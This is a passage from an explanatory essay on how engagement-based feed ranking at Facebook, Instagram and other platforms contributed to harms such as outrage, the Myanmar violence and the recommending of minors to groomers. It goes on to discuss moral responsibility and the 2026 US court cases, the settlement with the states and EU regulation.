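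6. The new feed suited them better, so they stayed longer, even after the campaign had ended.

The data fit this account. Over the next eight weeks, the share of game videos in the feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share of current affairs was 1.3% lower. The largest gains were in the kinds of video that the celebrities' fans had watched before the campaign. Viewing of live-streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, did not increase. But the researchers inferred the recommender's learning from changes in the feeds, because they couldn't observe it directly. Some of the effect may have come from the celebrities making the app more attractive. The effect is also surprisingly large for one short video.

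The platform did not foresee that a campaign meant to reduce late-night use would increase it. The recommender was still optimising for engagement, and it used people's reactions to the reminders to do so. Engineers could prevent this particular problem by leaving those reactions out of the training data. Stopping autoplay at 1 a.m. might be a simpler and more reliable way to reduce late-night use, and it gives the recommender nothing new to learn about people's tastes.

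### What would a redesign cost the company?

None of these experiments measured revenue, so the best available guide is time spent, which determines how many advertisements a platform can show. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X in the browser with the extension, so small changes in minutes were larger as percentages. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic cut Facebook use by about 7% and raised X use by about 16%. If advertising revenue fell in line with use, a company that earned $100 billion a year from a feed would lose about $7 billion. Stray and colleagues describe the effects on engagement as small, but a company might consider a loss of that size large.

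The increase on X is more encouraging. It suggests that X's ranking at the time wasn't the best one for keeping people on the site, so a different ranking could have been better for both the company and the public. But people may also have moved some of their time from Facebook to X, or from their phones to the browser, and such shifts wouldn't help the industry if it adopted the change everywhere.

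The evidence from the earlier experiment on X is less clear. The 2024 draft by Piccardi and colleagues reports no significant change in use, likes or reposts. But according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog reports that they reacted slightly more often to the posts they saw. A small loss of engagement is compatible with both the draft and The Decoder's account, since most of the draft's non-significant differences were in that direction.

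Short tests can exaggerate how much engagement a platform would lose by improving its feed. Facebook's extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, and a more pleasant feed could lower engagement at first but raise it later. Moehring and colleagues point out that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, so teams have little reason to wait for long-term results. They want platforms to exempt a random group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, compare them with everyone else, and publish the results after an independent audit. Such a comparison would also have detected the lasting effect of the sleep reminders.

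### Who decides what counts as a good post?

Every alternative to engagement requires someone to decide what to promote. It is easy to agree that a feed should not promote some of the eight attitudes that Piccardi and his co-authors used, such as support for political violence. Others, such as opposition to bipartisan cooperation, are ordinary political positions. Someone who believes the other party threatens democracy may have good reasons to oppose working with it. The rule that a post must express at least four of the attitudes protects many posts that take such positions, but probably not all.

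Bridging has its own bias towards whatever both sides already accept. In the United States in the 1850s, it would have favoured compromise over abolition. It can also disadvantage people who belong to neither of the two main groups. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but a ranking score can't easily distinguish a post that makes people angry about an injustice from one that just makes them angry.

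Classifiers also measure these qualities imperfectly. Stray and his co-authors dropped a score for nuance after finding that it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used that score, people who wanted more reach would soon have learned to write longer comments, and Goodhart's law would have applied to nuance as it does to likes.

These are serious objections to any particular ranking, but they don't justify continuing to rank posts by engagement. X's staff already make a value judgement when they decide that a reply weighs ten times as much as a like. Publishing the weights, as Moehring and colleagues recommend, would at least let outsiders argue about such judgements. Stanford reports that Piccardi's team has released its code, so other developers could build rankings that users can choose. Letting users choose to see fewer hostile posts raises far fewer worries about censorship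 than letting a company decide for everyone.

### From a browser extension to a whole platform

Browser extensions let researchers test rankings without a platform's permission, but these tests may underestimate the effect of a platform-wide change. The extensions didn't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to say that at least 30% of their social media use was on a computer. If the true share was 30% for everyone and the effect grew in proportion to use, changing phone feeds as well would raise the effect from 0.027 to about 0.09 standard deviations. Participants' friends also kept their old feeds and went on sharing the same posts. Creators had no reason to change what they wrote for a few thousand people, but a new ranking for everyone might encourage politicians and journalists to be more constructive.

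Creators might learn to game the new ranking, as they have with engagement, which would shrink its benefits. The participants also weren't typical. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of the people they screened. A change to political posts would do less for users who hardly see any. The Challenge included only the 9,386 people, out of about 17,000, who kept the extension installed for at least a week. Those who found the new feed or the extension annoying may have uninstalled it sooner, which they couldn't do if the platform changed its feed for everyone.

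In the sleep-reminder study, the platform's own recommender continued to learn from participants' clicks while the extension rearranged their posts. The recommender may have adapted to the new order, or counteracted it by supplying more of whatever still got a reaction. A company that adopted a new ranking could retrain the recommender to support it, which no extension can do. Companies could also measure the effects on friends and creators by changing the feeds of whole cities or groups of friends at once and comparing them with groups whose feeds stayed the same.

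## Whose choices produce these harms?

Researchers have tested redesigns that reduce some harms with little apparent downside, so a company that keeps its old ranking is making a choice, though rarely with the aim of doing harm. No evidence suggests that anyone at Facebook set out to make politics angrier or to introduce children to predators. Staff made smaller decisions about points, defaults and budgets, which caused harm when combined with what users and outsiders did. The table lists the main decisions and who typically makes them. The examples come from Meta because leaks and lawsuits have made many of its internal documents public.

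| Decision | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the system should maximise | Chief executive and senior product managers | Making interaction between friends the feed's goal in 2018 |
| How much each reaction counts | Ranking engineers and data scientists, with managers' approval | 30 points for a comment, 1 for a like |
| What the model learns from | Engineers | Treating a hostile comment as a sign of interest |
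| What happens if users change no settings | Product managers and designers | Whether a teenager's account is private |
| Which results can stop a launch | Senior executives | Rejecting a safety change that lowers engagement |
| How many people work on safety | Executives who set budgets | One Burmese-speaking moderator in 2014 |
| What to do about a warning | Safety and policy staff, whom executives can overrule | Limiting a fix to civic and health posts |

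### Facebook's points for comments

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. That December the company planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, according to internal documents seen by CNN's Metz. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018, he said that interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the decline in engagement was another reason, according to internal memos.

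Facebook measured success with a points system. A like earned 1 point, a reshare without text or any emoji reaction, whether anger or love, earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how well the people knew each other. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that reactions had counted five times as much as likes in the ranking since 2017. Staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed a stronger emotional response (Nieman Lab, 2021).

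In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking the list or arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes.

Facebook's staff suspected a problem early on. In the excerpt of Merrill and Oremus's report reprinted in Machine Learning Times, an employee warns that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replies, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. That April, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's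 social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80%, and that the team attributed this to the ranking change.

Politicians may like to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and Peretti's company had lost traffic after the change, but the data scientists had no such motive. They also had evidence about a remedy. One term in the ranking formula raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to share or comment on it. In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

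Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg about extending the change to other subjects. Her April 2020 memo records that he was open to testing it, but adds, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that Facebook did reduce the weights for reactions, which were worth between 0 and 2 points by September 2020. The company eventually set the value of an angry reaction to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to the blog post *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts.

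Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", since partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is true of the United States, but the data scientists had claimed only that the formula rewarded outrage and falsehood. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to deal with this. But Zuckerberg had limited that team's proposals.

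In early 2018, the extra anger was a side effect that some staff suspected but nobody had confirmed. The company knew about it by 2019. From April 2020, it left part of the problem in place because removing that part might have lowered the metric the change was meant to raise.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, killing thousands of people and driving more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Army officers and Buddhist nationalists had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, which was the main way most people in the country used the internet.

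United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that social media had played a "significant" role in Myanmar and that Facebook's response had been "slow and ineffective". They named the army as the main perpetrator and called for an independent investigation into how far Facebook posts had led to violence. Their discussion of Facebook did not mention ranking. One member of the mission, Chris Sidoti, later told Amnesty International that the investigators had no information about how the algorithms worked.

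Facebook commissioned its own review from BSR, a non-profit consultancy that kept control of the contents. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, summarised the review for the company and accepted that "we weren't doing enough" before 2018 to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* attributes the incitement to a minority of users. Warofka mentions the distribution of posts only among the remedies, in plans to show people fewer sensational ones. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argues that the review's findings differ from the newspaper coverage, which treated the review as a confession.

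Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concludes that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm, both by ignoring warnings and by running algorithms that promoted hatred.

The evidence of neglect is strong. Activists and academics repeatedly warned Facebook between 2012 and 2017. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on the platform and set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator at about that time. In March 2015 an employee at its headquarters asked the academic Matt Schissler whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it could.

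The company soon did more, which shows that it could have done so earlier. By November 2018 it had 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages. In the last quarter of 2017, it found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it. In the third quarter of 2018, it found 63% this way. These percentages don't show how much hate speech it missed. According to an internal document from July 2019, it acted on about 2% of the hate speech across the whole platform.

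There is less evidence about ranking. Most of the leaked documents that Amnesty quotes date from 2019 and 2020. In one case from 2020, staff found that more than 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, a leading anti-Rohingya figure whom Facebook had banned in 2018, came from Facebook playing it automatically after other videos. This shows what the recommender could do, but the finding dates from three years after the massacres. The switch to MSI came in January 2018, so it can't have contributed to the violence of 2017.

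Two pieces of evidence date from before the violence. In 2014, Facebook released stickers that users could post under hateful messages to promote peace. According to Schissler, the algorithm counted the stickers as engagement and showed the hateful posts to more people, much as the Chinese platform's sleep reminders increased late-night viewing. In about 2016, Facebook began sharing advertising revenue with publishers in Myanmar through its Instant Articles programme. Established media ran six of the country's ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in 2015, but only two by 2017 and none by 2018, as clickbait sites replaced them. Some of the clickbait sites published invented stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques.

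The company did not foresee the effect of the stickers, but it knew about the hatred and the risk of violence for years. Ranking plausibly made matters worse in 2017, but nobody has measured by how much. The army had used similar methods against civilians since the 1960s, and much of the violence might therefore have happened without Facebook. Moderation remains a problem. In a year-long study by Human Rights Myanmar, more than a third of the hate speech the group reported to Facebook was still public a month later, according to DVB's *Meta’s moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026).

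### Instagram's recommendations of minors to adults

The internal Instagram figure given earlier, that teenagers made up 26% of the people recommended to "groomers", is hard to interpret without a comparison. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) gives one from the same June 2019 report. Minors made up 27% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to groomers, almost four times the 7% it recommended to adults in general. Over three months, Instagram recommended 2 million minors' accounts to groomers. PYMNTS reports that 22% of these recommendations led to a request to follow the child.

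A recommender that suggests accounts similar to those a person already follows will suggest more children's accounts to someone who follows children, even if nobody designed it to. According to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, the company found in tests in June 2019 that the app did this and also showed these users photographs of teenagers.

Executives had already decided how much to spend looking for such problems. In May 2018 Guy Rosen, who led Meta's work on harmful content, warned that Instagram was "behind" in fighting it, including child exploitation. In February 2019 he wrote that he had raised the shortage of resources with Zuckerberg and concluded it "was deliberate", because Zuckerberg thought Instagram had another year or two to catch up. A planning document for the first half of that year ruled out "major proactive work" on several problems, including some forms of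 child exploitation. In testimony to the US Senate, Norring (2026), a critic of the companies, quoted a Meta employee as writing that child safety was "an explicit non-goal this half". The quotation doesn't show which team's goals the employee meant.

Meta says it began work in 2018 to restrict recommendations for potentially suspicious adults. In 2021 it introduced technology to stop such adults from finding minors' accounts, and Fortune (2024) reports that Instagram also began to limit adults' messages to minors that year. Instagram made teenagers' accounts private by default in September 2024. Rosen testified that it would be unfair to say Meta had starved Instagram's safety team, and that nobody in the industry had invested more.

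The engineers who built the recommender may well not have foreseen that it would match predators with children. Executives knew by June 2019 at the latest, and the main fix that Meta cites came about two years later. The employee's remark about People You May Know came before that fix, in October 2020, though it was only an estimate in a chat and the court doesn't say which app it concerned. But Meta must already have had some way to identify groomers' accounts in 2019, because it counted the recommendations made to them. It could have stopped recommending children to those accounts, even if the labels were too uncertain to justify banning people.

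### Does setting the objective make people responsible?

Before blaming someone for a harm, philosophers usually ask whether the person had control over what happened and whether they knew, or should have known, what would follow. The case against the companies rests on both:

1. A ranking system pursues the objective that people give it, using data and weights that people choose.
2. Those people could have chosen differently.
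3. At some point they had good evidence that their choices were contributing to serious harm.
4. People who knowingly keep contributing to a serious harm that they could reduce at a reasonable cost are to blame for it.

The first point needs qualifying, because a system can pursue its objective in ways that nobody wanted, as the Myanmar stickers show. But people also chose to count a sticker as approval. Most disputes are about how much a company should reasonably give up to prevent harm. Facebook lost no engagement when it stopped counting angry reactions, so it can't use such a loss to excuse the delay. A company that keeps infinite scroll has a better defence, because users may enjoy the feature and rivals also offer it.

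A Facebook employee made a more sweeping argument in a March 2020 memo, "Facebook and Responsibility", which Amnesty International quotes. The employee wrote that "there is no such thing as inaction on Feed", since the company must put posts in some order, and that ranking a post makes the company responsible for any harm it does. The ranking does help cause the harm, but the company isn't to blame for all of it, because even the best ranking of billions of posts will sometimes put a harmful one in front of someone. A fairer standard compares the ranking with the best affordable alternative. If a ranking leads to 100 cases of harm and the alternative would have led to 60, the company is to blame for at most 40. It may still owe help to the people harmed in the other 60 cases, since someone can have a duty to repair damage without being to blame for it.

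### Demand and competition

Companies can reply that they give people what they want. Facebook's users wrote the insults, chose whom to follow and decided to answer, and companies could argue that overriding those choices treats adults like children. Demand explains part of the harm. Many people seek out partisan material, and Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they attacked opponents because "you use what works".

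Engagement is poor evidence of what people want. A change to Facebook's feed in 2018 slowed the fall in comments, but many users surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse. Demand from users also can't justify harm to other people. Adults who followed children on Instagram may have liked its recommendations, but they couldn't consent to harm on the children's behalf, and Facebook's users in Myanmar couldn't consent on behalf of the Rohingya.

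The argument from competition is harder to answer. Suppose two platforms each make a profit of 10 if both give up a harmful feature and 8 if both keep it. If only one gives it up, it makes 4 and its rival makes 13. Each does better by keeping the feature whatever the other does, so both keep it and make 8 instead of 10. The cause is then structural, meaning that it lies in the rules and incentives everyone faces, and replacing one chief executive with a kinder one would change little. The New Mexico court accepted a version of this argument when it declined to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because restricting only Meta could have damaged the company unreasonably.

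Competition limits a company's choices but doesn't remove them. Facebook accepted a fall in time spent when it changed its ranking in 2018, so its leaders could accept some losses when they wanted to. It had little competition in Myanmar, where moderators would have cost a tiny part of its revenue. Where competition does prevent restraint, companies can still support rules that apply to all of them. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, even if they aren't to blame, and that those with more power have more of this responsibility. By that standard, the largest platforms and governments have a great deal of responsibility, though users have a little too.

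### Many hands and limited foresight

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Feeds have the same problem. An engineer proposes a ranking weight, a data scientist tests it, a manager approves it, and another team receives the complaints. None of them decides to promote insults, and each can truthfully say that others could have stopped it. Gizmodo, which published some of Facebook's ranking documents, describes a system that very few people seemed to understand.

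Thompson argued that we should still judge individuals by what they did and knew. The Meta documents make this easier because they show that the largest decisions reached a few people. An engineer who chose a weight in good faith bears little blame, and a data scientist who reported the damage may bear none. Zuckerberg set the condition on the wider fix and, according to Rosen, decided the level of safety staffing on Instagram. The company is also responsible for giving some employees the job of finding harm without the authority to stop it.

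Companies also argue that nobody could have foreseen these effects. James Barnes, a former Facebook employee, said the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the 2018 change might backfire. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict what the machines will learn and so can't fairly be blamed for it.

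This is a good defence for the first weeks after an honest mistake, but it weakens once evidence arrives, as it had in all three cases long before the main fixes. A company can also foresee that something will go wrong without knowing what. If it makes 100 ranking changes a year, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a serious unexpected harm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. It therefore has a duty to watch for harm and keep enough staff to respond. In a 2019 memo, a Facebook employee asked what happens when virality reaches places where people already believe the worst about an ethnic minority, and answered, "The honest answer is we don't know." That uncertainty was a reason for caution in such places, and Facebook had already been operating in one for years.

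The New Mexico court criticised Meta for being selective about what it could foresee. The company presented evidence that teenagers often get round its age checks, but expressed surprise that they didn't use its chatbots as instructed.

### Outsiders who abuse the system

For years Facebook described itself as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused in Myanmar, according to Fortune (2022). The moral idea behind this is sound. If a shop sells a man a kitchen knife and he stabs someone, we blame him because he chose to kill. Myanmar's soldiers also chose to kill. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 to establish the army's part in spreading hatred.

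But Facebook shares some of the blame with the soldiers. A shopkeeper who sells a man a knife after hearing him threaten his neighbour is partly to blame for what follows, and Facebook had received many warnings. Beyond supplying the tool, it paid clickbait publishers and played Wirathu's video to people who hadn't asked for it. Instagram itself suggested children to adults. A platform has a much better excuse for outsiders' abuse when it only stores their messages than when it chooses who sees them.

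Unlike a platform such as X, the operator of a deceptive bot network plans to deceive people. The Russian bot farm's operation would have failed if everyone had recognised its accounts as fake, whereas X would lose very little if nobody on it were deceived.

We therefore usually blame the operator more for the same deception. The platform's blame depends on what it knew and did. A host has done little wrong if it misses a well-hidden network. It is much more at fault if it finds the network and leaves it running to keep its user numbers up, or if it earns money from suspected fraud, as Meta did from scam advertisements. But intent is a poor guide to how much damage is done. Russia's posts on Twitter in 2016 had no measurable effect on votes, whereas a carelessly chosen weight in a ranking formula can affect billions of people.

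### "The algorithm did it"

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability. "The algorithm promoted hatred" blames the software and leaves out the people who set its objective and weights. The phrase can also make the result seem inevitable, even though staff can change a weight in an afternoon.

Yet the same phrase can point to a cause that people would otherwise miss. The UN investigators concentrated on hateful posts and how slowly Facebook removed them, which suggests hiring more moderators as the solution. Amnesty International asked why so many people saw the posts, which led it to examine the recommender and the payments to publishers. Blaming an algorithm is useful when it identifies a part that someone can change and test, as Facebook's staff did with predicted reshares.

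## What have courts and lawmakers held companies responsible for?

A company can be to blame for a harm without being legally liable for it, and American platforms have two strong defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, including a publisher's choice of what to print. Most American cases about feeds therefore depend on whether the lawsuit is about the company's own design or other people's posts.

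### Design or content?

Suppose a 14-year-old develops an eating disorder after months of watching diet videos. If her parents sue the platform for failing to remove the videos, Section 230 will probably defeat the claim, because strangers made the videos. If they sue because the app kept sending her notifications at 2 a.m., they have a better chance, since the company could have stopped the notifications without looking at any videos. The hardest case is a claim that the company's software recommended the videos to her, because it involves both the strangers' content and the company's own conduct.

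Appeals courts have disagreed about claims of this last kind.

| Case | Claim | Did Section 230 block it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Force v. Facebook* (Second Circuit, 2019) | Facebook recommended posts by Hamas to people likely to support it | Yes |
| *Lemmon v. Snap* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | A Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed encouraged reckless driving | No |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (Third Circuit, 2024) | TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old, who died copying it | No |
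| *M.P. v. Meta* (Fourth Circuit, 2025) | Facebook's ranking helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston | Yes |
| *TikTok v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (Nevada Supreme Court, 2025) | TikTok designed addictive features to keep young people on the app | No |

The Snapchat and Nevada claims didn't depend on what anyone had posted. The other three rulings are hard to reconcile. Section 230 protects companies when they publish other people's posts, and the Second and Fourth Circuits treated arranging those posts as part of publishing them. The Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendation as the company's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't cover.

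The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court found that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards. If a feed is the company's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230 may not. Companies answer that publishers have always chosen what to print, so a law that protects publishers must also protect that choice. The Supreme Court could have settled whether Section 230 does so in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case on other grounds. In *Moody*, it also left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to how users behave, which roughly describes engagement ranking.

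### What the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2026

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, California, is overseeing thousands of lawsuits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. She ruled that Section 230 blocked some of the claims, but she let others proceed. Meta and TikTok appealed before any trial and lost on 10 August.

News reports disagreed about what this meant, even within one outlet. The Next Web's *A US court just cleared thousands of social media harm lawsuits* (2026) described a ruling that "chips away at the legal shield", but the headline of another of its articles, *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026), contradicted this.

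In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit decided only when a company may appeal. A party normally has to wait for the final judgment, but courts make an exception for people with immunity from being sued at all, because a trial would destroy that immunity. Meta argued that Section 230 gives it such an immunity. The judges held that the law provides only a defence to liability, which Meta can still raise on appeal if it loses at trial. They also dismissed the plaintiffs' appeals, and didn't decide whether Section 230 blocks any of the claims. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, also says in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the court avoided this question.

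The ruling still had a large practical effect. Companies that lose an early Section 230 argument in the western states must now go through a trial, with their internal documents in evidence, before they can appeal. Four states' case against Meta opened in Oakland eight days after the ruling.

### The Los Angeles verdict

By then, two juries had decided against Meta. On 25 March 2026, a state jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. It held Meta 70% responsible, making its share $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors not to hold the companies liable for the content of the posts K.G.M. had seen.

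A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, even if it didn't intend harm. But half of the award was punitive, and California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety, so the jury could punish the companies for a side effect they knew about and left in place, without finding that they wanted to hurt anyone.

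The sum is trivial for either company. The verdict matters mainly because lawyers chose the case as a test for many similar ones. It doesn't bind other juries, but both sides use such results to estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

### New Mexico's fine and its "polluting factory"

In the first of two parts of New Mexico's case, a jury found on 24 March that Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms but wouldn't have if they had been properly informed of the risks. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

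In the second part, Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Older nuisance cases in the state concerned harms such as sewage in the groundwater and smoke from a junkyard. Meta compared its platforms to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but not to close. The judge accepted the comparison. In the 6 August judgment of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, he treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as pollution that spreads to schools, hospitals and the police.

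The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had asked for a 15-year programme, but he allowed five years, reasoning that a longer one would treat harms that don't yet exist. He also reduced the sum because other companies had contributed to the harm.

His decisions on design were mixed:

| Subject | Ordered for users under 18 | Refused |
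|---|---|---|
| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or in school hours, apart from urgent alerts and messages from contacts | |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them | |
| Time | At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together | |
| Strangers | No recommending minors to adults they aren't connected with, and no messages from such adults | A ban on encrypted messages on Facebook |
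| Age | Better prediction of users' ages, and proof of age from suspected under-13s | Stricter checks when people sign up |
| Ranking, infinite scroll and autoplay | Regular notices about risks and safety tools | Any change to the features themselves |
| Oversight | A public report from Meta twice a year | An independent monitor |

He also ordered Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors. The age checks are weak partly because COPPA, a federal children's privacy law, limits the data a company may collect from children under 13, even to find out their age.

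The judge agreed that ranking, infinite scroll and autoplay encourage compulsive use, but he was unwilling to restrict them at Meta alone. He thought restricting them might violate the First Amendment and Section 230 because they are closely tied to how Meta presents posts. Notifications and like counts are less closely tied to that presentation. He also considered the state's requests about ranking too vague to enforce.

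This is compatible with his earlier ruling that Section 230 didn't block the state's claim, because a court can make a company pay for the harm its design causes and still hesitate to tell it how to arrange other people's speech. Meta therefore has to pay for treating the effects of features it is allowed to keep. If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period stops running until the appeal is over.

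### The settlement with 47 states

Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several US territories during the second week of the Oakland trial. According to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), filed by the state attorneys general and Meta, the states had accused the company of misleading the public about its dangers and of collecting data from children under 13 in breach of COPPA. Meta denied breaking the law. The four states in the trial had sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms*.

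New Jersey's attorney general and Meta announced different totals for the settlement, as PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* explains. The attorney general announced up to $17.1 billion, of which $12.1 billion is guaranteed, while Meta announced about $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion is guaranteed. About 30% of the money is conditional under either total. The payment schedule attached to the settlement lists instalments for 51 jurisdictions and doesn't exactly match either total. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that Meta will pay over ten years, with at least $1.5 billion going to California.

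Meta would pay the conditional part, $5 billion or slightly more, only if its rivals, chiefly TikTok and YouTube, accepted equivalent restrictions and made comparable payments. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, describe three ways the restrictions could become binding on those rivals: a settlement of their own, a state or federal law, or verified voluntary compliance. Meta would then also have to lengthen its night-time block and tighten its daily limit. This addresses the competition problem that stopped the New Mexico judge, since Meta accepts the strictest rules only if its rivals do. It also gives the states a financial reason to pursue those rivals.

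The terms for teenagers, as listed by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta That Requires Design Changes* and by EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), include the following:

- a limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, which only a parent can raise
- no access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default
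- no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and silent ones during school hours
- hidden like and reaction counts by default
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- prompts that offer to turn off autoplay and personalised ranking

Meta also has a year to set up a system that can tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart to a required level of accuracy. An independent auditor will check its compliance for five years.

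The daily limit adds up to about 60 hours a month, which is stricter than New Mexico's limit of 90. But parents can lift the daily limit, whereas New Mexico's is mandatory. Personalised ranking stays on unless a teenager turns it off or a parent requires the chronological feed. Most people keep default settings, so most teenagers will probably keep seeing a feed ranked for engagement, though for fewer hours.

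Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day, 26 August. According to the Daily Journal, she worried that teenagers would find ways round the controls, that some have parents who can't or won't supervise them, and that the conditional payments might never fall due. But she didn't want to prolong the litigation "for a tweak". Florida refused to join. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts" and promised to go to trial, Orlando Weekly reported. The settlement doesn't end the lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

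### Europe's duties on systemic risk

The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators act without an injured user or a jury. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their design, including their recommenders, could harm things such as elections, fundamental rights, public health and children's well-being, and then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The duty covers foreseeable effects, whether or not anyone intended them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

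These large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. This version doesn't have to be the default, and it can rank posts by general popularity instead of chronologically. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect Dutch users' choice of such a feed, because its apps kept switching them back to the profiled one. The rules for advertisements are stricter. Platforms may not show profiling-based advertisements to anyone they are reasonably certain is a minor, or use sensitive data such as religion or sexual orientation to target advertisements at people of any age.

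In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. Part of the fine was for deceptive design, because X sold blue "verified" checkmarks to anyone without meaningfully checking who was behind the account. Users could easily mistake an impostor or a bot for the real person. The Act doesn't require platforms to verify users, but it prohibits them from falsely claiming that they have. The rest of the fine was for obstructing researchers' access to data and for an inadequate public archive of advertisements. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

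The first binding decision on addictive design came in August 2024, when TikTok committed to withdraw from the EU a programme that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender breach the Act, and that its screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time and change its recommender. TikTok can respond to these accusations before a final decision. The features are largely the same ones that the New Mexico judge thought only lawmakers could regulate, and the Commission can apply the same rules to all the large platforms.

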